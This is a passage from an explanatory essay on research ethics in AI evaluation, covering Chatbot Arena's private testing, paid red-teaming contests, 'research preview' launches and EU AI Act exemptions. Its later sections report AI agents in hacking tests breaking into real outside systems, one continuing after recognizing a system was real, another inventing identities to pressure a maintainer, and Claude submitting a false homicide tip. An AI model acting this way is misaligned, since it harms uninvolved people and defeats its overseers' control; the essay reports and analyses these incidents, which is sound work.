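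The early terms already allowed anyone to make commercial use of the data, so the company did not take votes that volunteers had given only to science. But Arena is now best placed to benefit. Under the open license, a student and a large company could use the same published conversations. Arena still publishes some of its data, but its terms do not commit it to publishing any particular share, and it now also sells evaluations based on the votes. European voters from the early period might also have an argument under purpose limitation, since they gave their data to something described as research, though it would only cover data that can still be traced to them.

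### Private tests and unequal data

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena had favored a few large developers. They used records of about 2 million votes on 243 models, including 5,800 matchups they had collected from the site themselves. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes competing models. They disclosed that they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals.

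The researchers' most damaging finding was that a developer could privately test unreleased models under code names, see the scores and choose which one to release. They counted 27 such models from Meta between January and March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on the site's separate leaderboard for images. They found none from university laboratories.

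Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result, because part of any high score is luck. The Cohere team showed this by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap is unsurprising, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, but a company that could publish only the higher score would gain several places without having a better model. If a company entered 27 identical copies with margins of that size, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Real variants differ, so a company would also be picking a model that voters liked more. Two different versions of a larger model, also entered by the team, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

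(The voters in these trials did not know that they were comparing copies for an experiment, and neither did the site. The researchers used only two copies, to limit how much of the volunteers' time they took up.)

The second complaint was about unequal access to data. A developer that hosts its own model receives every prompt the site sends to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of the site's data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7 percent combined. Part of the difference came from how often the site showed each model. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 percent of matchups, compared with 3.3 percent for the startup Reka. The site had also quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired.

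This data helps models win votes. The researchers trained versions of a small model on different mixtures of examples. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The benefit on other tasks was limited. A company that trains on volunteers' prompts may therefore rise in the ranking without its model improving much at other tasks.

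#### The organizers' reply

LMArena disputed the findings, TechCrunch reported in April 2025. It said it had published information about pre-release testing since March 2024, and that developers who submit fewer models than their rivals are not being treated unfairly. It rejected the proposal to publish every private score, because outsiders cannot try an unreleased model for themselves. It was more open to changing how it chose models for matchups.

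The first point is partly right. LMSYS's 2024 policy said that developers could test unreleased models anonymously and receive the ratings privately, so calling private testing undisclosed is an exaggeration. But the policy set no limit on the number of variants, and a reader would not have guessed that one company was testing 27. The absence of university models is also weak evidence of favoritism, since few universities have dozens of large models to test.

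Arena now makes a better argument in its FAQ, which is that AI companies always try many versions before a release, and doing this on a public site gives ordinary people a say in which one they get. That is a fair defense of private testing as product development, but it does little to justify treating the winning score as an independent measurement. If Arena scores the released model only on new votes, the part of the model's lead that came from luck should fade, but the company will still have used unpaid voters to tune its product to their taste.

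The study would be harder to repeat today. LMArena's September 2025 terms prohibited automated or manual scraping of data from the site, expressly including model names, and the current terms do too. Researchers can still use what Arena chooses to publish, but the private variants were found only because someone looked for them.

### People who attack models for pay or prizes

Voting on two answers is rarely unpleasant. Red-teaming can be, because a tester who succeeds has to read what the model produces.

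Anthropic, an AI company, ran one of the first large red-teaming exercises. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) published 38,961 attacks on models of several sizes. The results ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical advice. The researchers recruited 324 Americans, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Most earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations, which the researchers calculated was at least California's minimum wage. A small group hired through Upwork earned $20 an hour.

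The researchers warned the workers that they might see disturbing material and told them to stay with subjects they could tolerate. They also surveyed the workers' moods and, on average, found more positive feelings than negative ones. That is encouraging, but workers who found the work upsetting could stop, and would then have filled in fewer surveys. About 50 workers produced some 80 percent of the attacks, so a few people had much heavier exposure than the average suggests.

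The workers' choices became training data as well as test results. At each turn the model gave two answers, the worker picked the more harmful one, and the researchers used these choices to train a second model to score harmlessness. Anthropic then used the workers' attacks as training prompts in its December 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, a method it later applied to its commercial model, Claude. This does not prove that any particular worker's conversation was used to train Claude, but it makes the safety study hard to separate from product development. The separation would be artificial anyway, since the researchers looked for faults in order to fix them.

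In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security services, held a public competition with the UK's AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, for instance by revealing private data, and that more than 60,000 attempts succeeded. The prizes totaled about $170,000, or less than 10 cents per attempt. The money went to people who did well, so most attempts earned nothing.

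Few contestants probably relied on that money. People enter such contests for fun, practice and reputation, and the simulated tasks were mostly less distressing than trying to elicit abuse. The organizers turned the strongest attacks into a benchmark and tested 19 models on it. Developers can learn from successful attacks what to train against, even though a benchmark is not training data. Contestants' unpaid attempts can therefore improve a commercial product, just as crowdworkers' paid attempts can.

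The conditions of long-term contractors are more worrying. In January 2025, several former workers sued Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, in California. They alleged that they had to write and review violent and abusive material without adequate psychological support, and that some of them developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Scale AI said that it warned workers about sensitive material, let them opt out and offered them wellness programs. Although these are allegations, they illustrate the risks of doing this work every day, which a single warning at the start would do little to reduce.

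### Are the testers human subjects?

A university that ran one of these exercises with federal money might need ethics review under the Common Rule, depending partly on whether the researchers were collecting information "about" the testers. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) found that some institutions treated every crowdworker as a human subject, while others treated almost none that way. It also found that few machine learning papers that used crowdworkers mentioned an ethics committee.

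They answer that it depends on what the researchers want to learn. Someone who labels photographs of cats is supplying information about cats, and is more like an extra member of the research team than a subject. If the researchers instead ask whether tired people label cats less accurately, the workers are human subjects because the information is about them, even though the task is the same. A red-teamer can be in both positions at once, providing information about the model in the transcript of an attack and about themselves in the mood survey afterwards.

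This creates a way around review. It takes two teams:

1. A team pays workers to attack a chatbot. It deals with them directly but studies only the chatbot, so on this reading it has no human subjects. It publishes the transcripts with a code in place of each worker's name.
2. Another team downloads the transcripts and studies the workers, for example to find out which of them become more aggressive over time. This research is about people, but the team never meets them and cannot readily identify them, so it has no human subjects either.

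A single team that planned both the dataset and the later study would have been doing human subjects research from the start. When separate teams do the work, they can evade the rules for that research without intending to. Machine learning researchers often publish a dataset before anyone has thought of the later questions, so the first team cannot ask for consent to the later study.

People vote on Chatbot Arena to compare models, but their votes have also been used to study the voters themselves. LMSYS published some of the votes with coded user numbers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* then used votes from the site to study whether voters' standards had risen. The public had been judging the same unchanged models for many months, so a change in the verdicts could reflect a change in the voters. The study looks harmless, and hardly any voter would object to it, but another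 team could use the site's data in the same way to infer voters' politics or mental health from their prompts.

The argument depends on a narrow reading of "about", and the health secretary's advisory committee, SACHRP, rejected a similar reading in its 2022 advice on AI. If regulators followed SACHRP, more crowdworkers would count as subjects at the first stage, which would close much of the gap. Ethics committees would also receive much more routine labeling work, which they would have to check even though they could exempt most of it. Without federal support, neither Anthropic nor Gray Swan would have needed ethics review under either reading.

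### The case for labor and contract law

Perhaps ethics review is the wrong protection for these people. A crowdworker who attacks chatbots for a living needs much the same things as a content moderator, such as fair pay, limits on exposure to disturbing material, and treatment and compensation if the work makes them ill. An ethics committee can ask about payment and risk before a study starts, but it does not enforce wages or pay for lost earnings. Committees also worry that high pay might tempt people to take risks, but low pay is usually the bigger problem for a worker doing a necessary and unpleasant job.

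The weakness of this argument is that American labor law gives its main protections to employees, and companies usually hire crowdworkers as independent contractors, who normally have no right to the minimum wage or workers' compensation. So calling red-teamers workers helps them only if a court or legislature also treats them as employees, or extends some protections to contractors. Research rules also offer protections that employment often doesn't, above all an explanation of the study's purpose and a right to stop at any time without penalty. A contractor who refuses an upsetting task may reasonably fear getting fewer tasks afterwards.

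People who vote on Arena are closer to customers. They come for free access to good models, they can leave whenever they like, and the risk to most of them is small. A medical consent form would be excessive for someone comparing two chatbots' recipes. But contract law mostly enforces the terms the company wrote, and few people read terms before trying a chatbot. A voter who objected to Arena's use of one conversation would normally have to pursue individual arbitration over something worth a few cents.

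## Products released as research previews

LMSYS's early notice to Chatbot Arena voters called the site a research preview. OpenAI had already used the phrase for ChatGPT, which it opened to the public on November 30, 2022. Companies use labels like "research preview" or "experimental" to say that a product is unfinished and that they want to learn from how people use it. But an ethics committee seldom reviews such a release, and the company may start charging for it within weeks.

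### ChatGPT

In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) said it wanted "to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses". It was most interested in harmful answers that came up when nobody was trying to trick the model, and in risks it had not thought of. It also asked people to report when its content filter blocked something harmless or missed something harmful. Anyone who sent feedback could enter a contest to win up to $500 in credits for OpenAI's paid services.

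OpenAI was fairly open that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, gave a different answer when someone rephrased a question, and followed some harmful instructions. In a notice, it told new users that its trainers might review their conversations to improve its systems, and asked them not to share sensitive information. The notice was much clearer than the general data policy Facebook had relied on for its News Feed experiment. But OpenAI did not add a setting that let people keep new conversations out of training until April 2023.

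A million people signed up for ChatGPT within days, according to *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*. *ChatGPT (Nov 2022)*, an unsigned history, gives a figure of 100 million users by January 2023, which was originally an estimate by outside analysts. On February 1, nine weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Plus, a subscription for $20 a month.

OpenAI kept calling the free version of ChatGPT a research preview after it introduced a paid plan. An April 2023 copy of the launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT* (2022), links to the paid plan above the sentence about the free research preview. The label stayed on the chat page into that summer and later disappeared, but OpenAI seems never to have announced the preview's end. The post is still online with the same sentence, under a note that ChatGPT has "evolved substantially since then".

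It is hard to say when ChatGPT's commercialization began, because OpenAI's research and sales overlapped. Paige's license and sale, by contrast, each have a date. People who reported faults in ChatGPT in December were improving a product that OpenAI was selling by February. Most of them probably didn't mind, since they were getting a useful tool for free.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had made two sets of voluntary public promises about safety reports before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), Google and other companies agreed to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for "all new significant model public releases" more powerful than the existing frontier. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google agreed to assess risks before deploying a model, to be open about how it did so, and to explain "how, if at all" governments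 and other outsiders took part. The text of the Seoul agreement, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), defines "frontier AI" but not "deploying".

The campaign group PauseAI later compared the Seoul promises with what Google did, in PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Its timeline, with dates from Google's announcements and press reports added, looks like this:

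| Date in 2025 | Who could use the model | What Google published about safety |
|---|---|---|
| March 25 | Anyone on Google's free developer site, and paying subscribers in the Gemini app | No report |
| March 29 | All users of the Gemini app, starting on the web | No report |
| April 4 | Developers could also pay for much heavier use | No report |
| April 16 | No major change | A short model card, with a brief section on safety tests |
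| April 28 | No major change | A 17-page document on specific tests, mentioning unnamed outside testers |
| June 17 | General release | A longer technical report later in the month |

On April 3, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said the release had no model card because it was "experimental". According to TIME, Doshi said Google had already run safety tests. The aim of such releases was to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before the production launch, when Google would publish the card.

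The word "limited" in this explanation is hard to reconcile with how widely Google offered the model. Five days before Doshi spoke, Google had made it available to all its free users, saying in a post quoted in Android Central's *Google is gifting its best AI model yet* that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". The day after Doshi spoke, Google began selling access. SiliconANGLE's *Google makes its reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in public preview* (2025) reports that developers could now send up to 2,000 requests a minute, up from five.

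The programmer Simon Willison noticed that Google offered developers the same model under two names, with "exp" in the free version's name and "preview" in the paid version's. Google used data from the free tier to improve its products, but not data from the paid tier. People using the experimental version were therefore contributing to Google's development work, which customers could avoid by paying for the preview version.

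#### Whether Google broke its promises

In August 2025, 63 British legislators signed PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind. They argued that an "experimental" label "does not absolve Google of its safety obligations", and that a company has deployed a model once anyone on the internet can use it. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It had earlier told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on them was "inaccurate".

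The critics are right that the experimental label doesn't excuse Google, because the White House pledge covers public releases and makes no exception for experimental ones. Google could hardly argue that the model was too weak to count, since Kavukcuoglu (2025) described it in the launch post, *Gemini 2.5*, as "our most intelligent AI model" and said it led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Google's best defense is that the wording of neither pledge set a deadline for the safety report. But such a report is most useful to people who are deciding whether to rely on a model, and by April 16 they had been making that decision without one for three weeks.

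The complaint about outside testing is less clear-cut. Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had not answered direct questions about whether British or American government testers had seen the model. Google told TIME in August that it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute, but only after the March release. PauseAI calls the earlier silence an explicit violation. Google could reply that companies committed in Seoul to explain how outsiders take part in general, not to name the testers of each model. The commitment to external evaluations also applies only "as appropriate".

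The delay may have done no harm in this case. According to TIME, the April 28 document described "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. Until then, the public could only trust Google that the improvements were not dangerous.

### What a label changes

Google still uses both "preview" and "experimental" as labels. Its 2026 developer documentation says that a preview model "may be used for production", that it usually costs money, and that developers will get at least two weeks' notice before it is withdrawn. Experimental models, according to the documentation, are typically unsuitable for production. In March 2025, Google had described experimental models as "available in Preview" and not for production use. It said it released them to gather feedback, get updates to developers quickly, and show off "the pace of innovation".

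A product can lose its preview label without any change to the model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro became generally available, Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, told developers that it was identical to the June 5 preview. The label did affect documentation, because Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report only after general release. Google could therefore delay the report by keeping the model in preview.

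A preview can come with a model card on the day of its release. Google also released Gemini 3 Pro as a preview in November 2025, and Willison lists its model card among the documents that came out the same day. Companies can also use labels other than "preview" to excuse a missing report. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust' over delayed Gemini* (Nolan, 2025) notes that OpenAI justified publishing no safety report for GPT-4.1 by saying it was "not a frontier model".

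Companies can also limit access for other reasons. In September 2026, Google restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, to keep the service reliable, so users cannot infer from the restriction whether the models are safe.

#### In law

Calling ChatGPT a research preview did not make it research in the regulatory sense. Without federal money, a private company's launch would have been outside the Common Rule whatever OpenAI called it. European data protection law applied whatever OpenAI called it, too. In March 2023, while the free version still had its label, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It found that OpenAI had not properly informed people, did not check users' ages, and appeared to have no legal basis for collecting so much personal data for training. OpenAI restored the service about a month later, after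 adding notices and a way to object. (The EU's AI Act, which came later, attaches many duties to placing a model on the market, which a company can do without charging for it.)

Labels such as "experimental" matter more in contracts. In its March 2025 documentation, Google warned that it could swap one experimental model for another without notice, which would make it hard for a developer to claim that Google had promised a stable service. Paying customers may not take such warnings very seriously. When Google replaced the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in May, some developers complained that the change had broken their apps.

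#### In users' minds

People are probably more forgiving of mistakes in a product labeled a preview. That seems fair when the warning is accurate and easy to see, as OpenAI's was. But the word "research" may lead some users to assume that someone independent has checked the risks, as an ethics committee would for a university study. A company can also undercut its own warning by praising the product. Google described a model as both "experimental" and its "most intelligent", which gives users reasons both to doubt its answers and to trust them. A fairly inexpensive survey could show how users weigh these words.

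### The case for learning from real use

OpenAI had a serious argument for releasing ChatGPT when it did. It follows an approach it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, learns from what goes wrong, and uses the lessons in the next, more capable one. In the launch post, OpenAI said that experience with GPT-3 and its programming model Codex had shaped ChatGPT's safeguards. It hoped that a simple public interface would prompt users to report problems it did not yet know about.

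A large release can reveal rare faults that a small test would probably miss. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to one user in 100,000, a test with 10,000 people has only about a 10 percent chance of producing a case, while a release to a million people would produce about ten. But if the chatbot also has a fault that affects one user in 1,000, the small test would produce about ten cases, enough to notice and fix it, while going straight to a million people would produce about 1,000.

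This is an argument for adding users in steps, and OpenAI had done something like that before. In 2019 it released GPT-2, an earlier language model, in four sizes over nine months, and it later kept a waiting list for GPT-3 for more than a year. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public all at once, and the steps were between successive models rather than groups of users.

Releases also put pressure on competitors. DeepMind had a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, called Sparrow, but had held it back for safety reasons, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. In March 2023, Google released its own chatbot, Bard, to the public and called it an experiment. Google might have done so anyway, but a company that releases a product to learn from it can't control how fast its rivals follow.

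### Van de Poel's conditions

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks that launching any technology that people have little experience with is a social experiment, whether or not its maker calls it one. A post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) illustrates the idea with the iPhone, which Apple could launch without the decade of trials that a new cancer drug would need.

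In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) starts from the problem that a technology is easy to change only before its effects are known. By the time they are clear, society may depend on it too much to change it. Because the effects can only be partly predicted, he recommends introducing technology gradually and watching what happens. OpenAI takes a similar view, but van de Poel attaches conditions.

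He does not make individual informed consent one of them. A company can't identify everyone whom a new technology will affect, a single refusal could block something of great benefit, and the information people need may not exist yet. Instead he went back to four principles of medical ethics (avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and justice) and worked out sixteen conditions from them. The verdicts on ChatGPT's launch in the last two columns are rough judgments:

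| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn about risks and benefits | Partly | OpenAI had learned from earlier models, but could have run a large test with invited users first. |
| 2. Monitoring that respects privacy | Partly | OpenAI collected reports and filtered content, but its trainers could read conversations. |
| 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Mostly | OpenAI could change ChatGPT or switch it off at any time. It promised updates but set no conditions for stopping. |
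| 4. Containment of risks as far as reasonable | Partly | OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added a filter, but expected both to miss some. |
| 5. Deliberate, gradual scaling up | No | The public could sign up from the first day. |
| 6. Flexibility, without lock-in | Partly | The software was easy to change. Stopping became harder once OpenAI had subscribers and rivals had launched chatbots. |
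| 7. No damage to society's resilience | Unclear | Schools had no warning, but meeting a weaker chatbot first may have prepared them for stronger ones. |
| 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefit | Yes | People already found earlier models useful for writing and programming. |
| 9. Clear responsibilities | Partly | OpenAI ran the service, but no outside body had an agreed role in evaluating or stopping it. |
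| 10. Informed subjects | Partly | Users saw warnings, but other people whom ChatGPT affected did not. |
| 11. Approval by a democratically legitimate body | No | No such body approved the launch. |
| 12. Influence over the experiment | Partly | Users could report faults but had no say in whether the release continued. |
| 13. Freedom to withdraw | Partly | Users could leave, but could not remove the influence of past conversations from a trained model. |
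| 14. Protection of vulnerable people | Mostly not | The filter gave everyone some protection, but OpenAI did not check ages. |
| 15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits | Partly | Free access spread the benefits widely, but some costs fell on people who had not chosen to use ChatGPT. |
| 16. Reversible harm, or compensation | No | OpenAI could correct the model but offered no compensation scheme for harm already done. |

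Van de Poel warns against using the conditions as a checklist. Each is an obligation that a stronger moral reason can override, so counting how many OpenAI met would not settle whether it should have launched.

Condition 11 is the most demanding. Hardly any consumer software gets democratic approval, and requiring it for everything new would delay many harmless products. OpenAI could also argue that elected legislatures had left companies free to launch chatbots, although few legislators had thought much about the question in 2022.

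The failure on condition 5 is harder to excuse, because OpenAI could have used a waiting list, as it had for GPT-3. With a waiting list, OpenAI would have learned about rare faults more slowly and a competitor might have got ahead, but other people would have had more time to prepare. Within a week of the launch, Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT because too many were wrong and its volunteer moderators could not keep up. The moderators had not signed up for a research preview, and they could not avoid its effects by closing an account.

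Van de Poel and three co-authors have since used the conditions as a basis for practical procedures for trials of AI in education, in *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025). They argue that ethics committees' current procedures do not take AI's particular risks into account. The conditions are much easier to meet in a school trial than in a launch to the whole public, because a school trial has a start date, a known group of students and usually someone who can call it off.

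## Capability tests and the EU's research exemption

AI companies also run capability tests, which measure what a model can do, including dangerous things. A test of hacking ability should affect far fewer people than a public launch, because the model is supposed to attack invented targets inside a closed computer environment. In 2026, several of these tests reached real organizations that knew nothing about them. The European Commission is considering whether to open formal investigations, and its power to do so depends partly on what the research exemptions in the EU's AI Act cover.

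### Who was affected and when they found out

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, caught an AI agent breaking into its systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company announced the attack on July 16 and went to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had done it. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability, and they had broken into Hugging Face to get the test answers. On July 28 OpenAI added that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services, and into a few more during other tests.

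One of the models was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The company shut it down and restricted researchers' access to it. It also imposed stricter controls on its research systems, accepting that they would slow the work. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had acted without malicious intent.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three outside organizations, in incidents going back to April. It notified the organizations on July 27. The two it reached had noticed nothing, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published the report three days later.

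In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data, and continued after recognizing that the system was real. In another, harmful code that Claude had published ran on 15 outside systems, one of which belonged to a security company that Claude had not been targeting. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day the search began, and promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on the outside firms that build its test environments. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training.

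Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, from January, that the search had missed. The company discovered it in August, when it found overlooked records while assembling material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI. Preparing for outside review had therefore helped uncover the break-in. By September, Anthropic had notified everyone affected and searched about 481 million records, finding nothing else as serious.

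The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident while testing several companies' models. It deliberately gave the models internet access and tested them with some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst, an agent invented identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the first alert and later worked with GitHub to notify the users the agent had interacted with. It will now require a reason for giving a test internet access.

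### The false tip in Philadelphia

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious but more varied behavior. In different cases, Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, or worked around restrictions, for example to reach data that required a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal.

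One of these agencies was the Philadelphia police. On July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic's instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page gave no description of a suspect.

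The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it 81 days later, when Anthropic told them on October 7, and they called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes their statement that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families". Anthropic said it was changing Claude's training. It also cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior.

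"Minimal" seems a fair description of the tip's effect, though a slightly more convincing tip might have wasted some of the detectives' time or given a family false hope. Anthropic also can't take credit for a spam filter as a safeguard.

### Two exemptions in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI mainly as a product. It distinguishes between a model, which is the trained component, and a system, which is the usable tool built around it. Many of the Act's duties begin when a company places a model or system on the market, which means first making it available in the EU in the course of commercial activity. Others begin with putting into service, which applies only to systems and includes a company's own use of a system in the EU for its intended purpose.

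Two paragraphs of Article 2 exempt research:

- Article 2(6) exempts systems and models, with their output, that someone developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development".
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model before it reaches the market or goes into service. It does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and other EU law still applies to the work.

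The exemption in Article 2(6) depends on purpose and can last as long as the purpose does. Because the one in Article 2(8) depends on timing instead, it covers even a company whose aims are entirely commercial. Neither exempts a chatbot's maker from the Act just because scientists use the chatbot, since under the preamble ordinary products used in research remain subject to the rules.

Under the Act's definition, the exception for real-world testing covers only temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Before testing most high-risk systems this way, a company needs a regulator's approval of its plan and, except in some police work, the informed consent of participants.

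#### A university's model

Suppose a Dutch university trains a model to score recorded job interviews in order to study whether interviewers penalize certain accents. Article 2(6) exempts the model as long as its only purpose is scientific research.

A recruitment company then licenses the model and sells a tool that ranks applicants. The research exemption does not cover the tool, which the Act classes as high-risk. The company has to meet requirements for documentation, human oversight and training data, and its data practices must take account of where the data came from and, for personal data, why they were originally collected. American rules on de-identified data hardly ever require a company to consider the research stage in this way. The Act's requirement is meant mostly to protect the applicants the tool will rank. The people in the recordings get no new right to refuse, and would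 have to rely on the GDPR's purpose limitation.

#### A company's unreleased model

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model that it hopes to sell, and tests it for four months in a closed environment. Article 2(8) exempts the tests. If the company abandons the model, the exemption may never end. If the company opens the model to the European public, the exemption ends that day, even if access is free and the company calls it a research preview.

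The boundary is less clear for the most powerful models. Their providers must assess and reduce risks to the EU that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the criteria for this category, and they can learn this before training ends. It is hard to see how a company could carry out those duties if the law did not apply to anything before release.

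#### An unreleased model that staff use every day

Finally, suppose 300 engineers in Dublin use an unreleased model every day to write software. By using this tool in the EU for its intended purpose, the company has probably put it into service and so lost the exemption in Article 2(8). The company could instead claim the exemption in Article 2(6) by arguing that its engineers are doing AI research. That would fail if they also used the tool to repair the billing system, because research would no longer be its only purpose.

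Being covered may not change much, however. Few duties apply to a coding assistant as a system, though many more would apply if the personnel department began using it to rank applicants. The heavier duties for powerful models begin when a model is placed on the market. According to the preamble, they should not apply to a company's own model if its use is limited to internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. An assistant that helps engineers maintain a product might count as essential, but that is far from certain.

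If the same engineers worked in San Francisco, the company would not be using the system in the EU. It might still be covered if someone in the EU used the system's output. Lawyers could dispute whether a finished app counts as output of the tool that helped write it.

### Does an escape bring a test under the Act?

The Commission and its critics disagree about how the Act applies when a model being tested affects people outside the test. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the Act's drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and that it is a stretch to call an escaped agent "put into service".

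An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and "has an impact on the EU market". The official gave the example of Hugging Face, which operates worldwide and has customers in the EU who were affected by the incident. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

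That comparison explains why a regulator would want the power, but not where the Act grants it. Article 2(8) does not mention effects. Its exception for real-world testing doesn't fit well either, because OpenAI and Anthropic meant their hacking tests to stay in simulated environments, and neither was checking whether a product met the Act's requirements. On a literal reading, a company that carefully plans a trial with real people needs more permission than one whose closed test accidentally reaches them. Scannell seems right about a model still in development, even if the result is odd.

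The Commission has a better argument about models that were already released. Article 2(8) covers only work done before a model reaches the market or goes into service. OpenAI names GPT-5.6 Sol alongside "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already out. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model in the Philadelphia incident, had been on sale since October 2025. A company could reply that it tested a different version from the one it sells, because hacking tests usually run without some of the safeguards that customers get. But removing safeguards for a test does not make aAreleased model unreleased, just as a car model is still on sale when a test driver removes the speed limiter.

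The argument about development risks is also stronger than the virus comparison. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the Commission can ask whether a company that sells powerful models in the EU properly assessed the risks of developing them, without having to show that an escape put anything into service.

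This works less well for prototypes. OpenAI never intended to release its more capable model, and the Claude model in one of Anthropic's three incidents was a research model with no planned general release. A law whose duties begin when a model goes on the market does the least to constrain a model that will never be released, even if it is the most dangerous one a company has.

#### The state of the inquiries

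In October the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, sent requests for information to both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She said the first requests had gone to providers of the world's most advanced models.

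On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. Stanciuc, writing on December 6, quotes a spokesperson who was more cautious, saying that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". Nobody has found that either company broke the Act.

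The Commission also wants to know whether the break-ins hit organizations based in the EU. Anthropic has not named the organizations its models entered. If none of them had any connection to Europe, the theory about effects on the EU market would not apply to those incidents.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026, after the hacking incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore dispute penalties for the tests themselves, as well as whether the Act applies.

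Other laws do not depend on whether a model was on the market. The FTC sent both companies demands for documents about safety incidents on October 14, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarizes. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Hacking laws usually depend on what a person knew or intended, so they are hard to apply to a break-in that no person ordered.

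### Room for regulatory arbitrage

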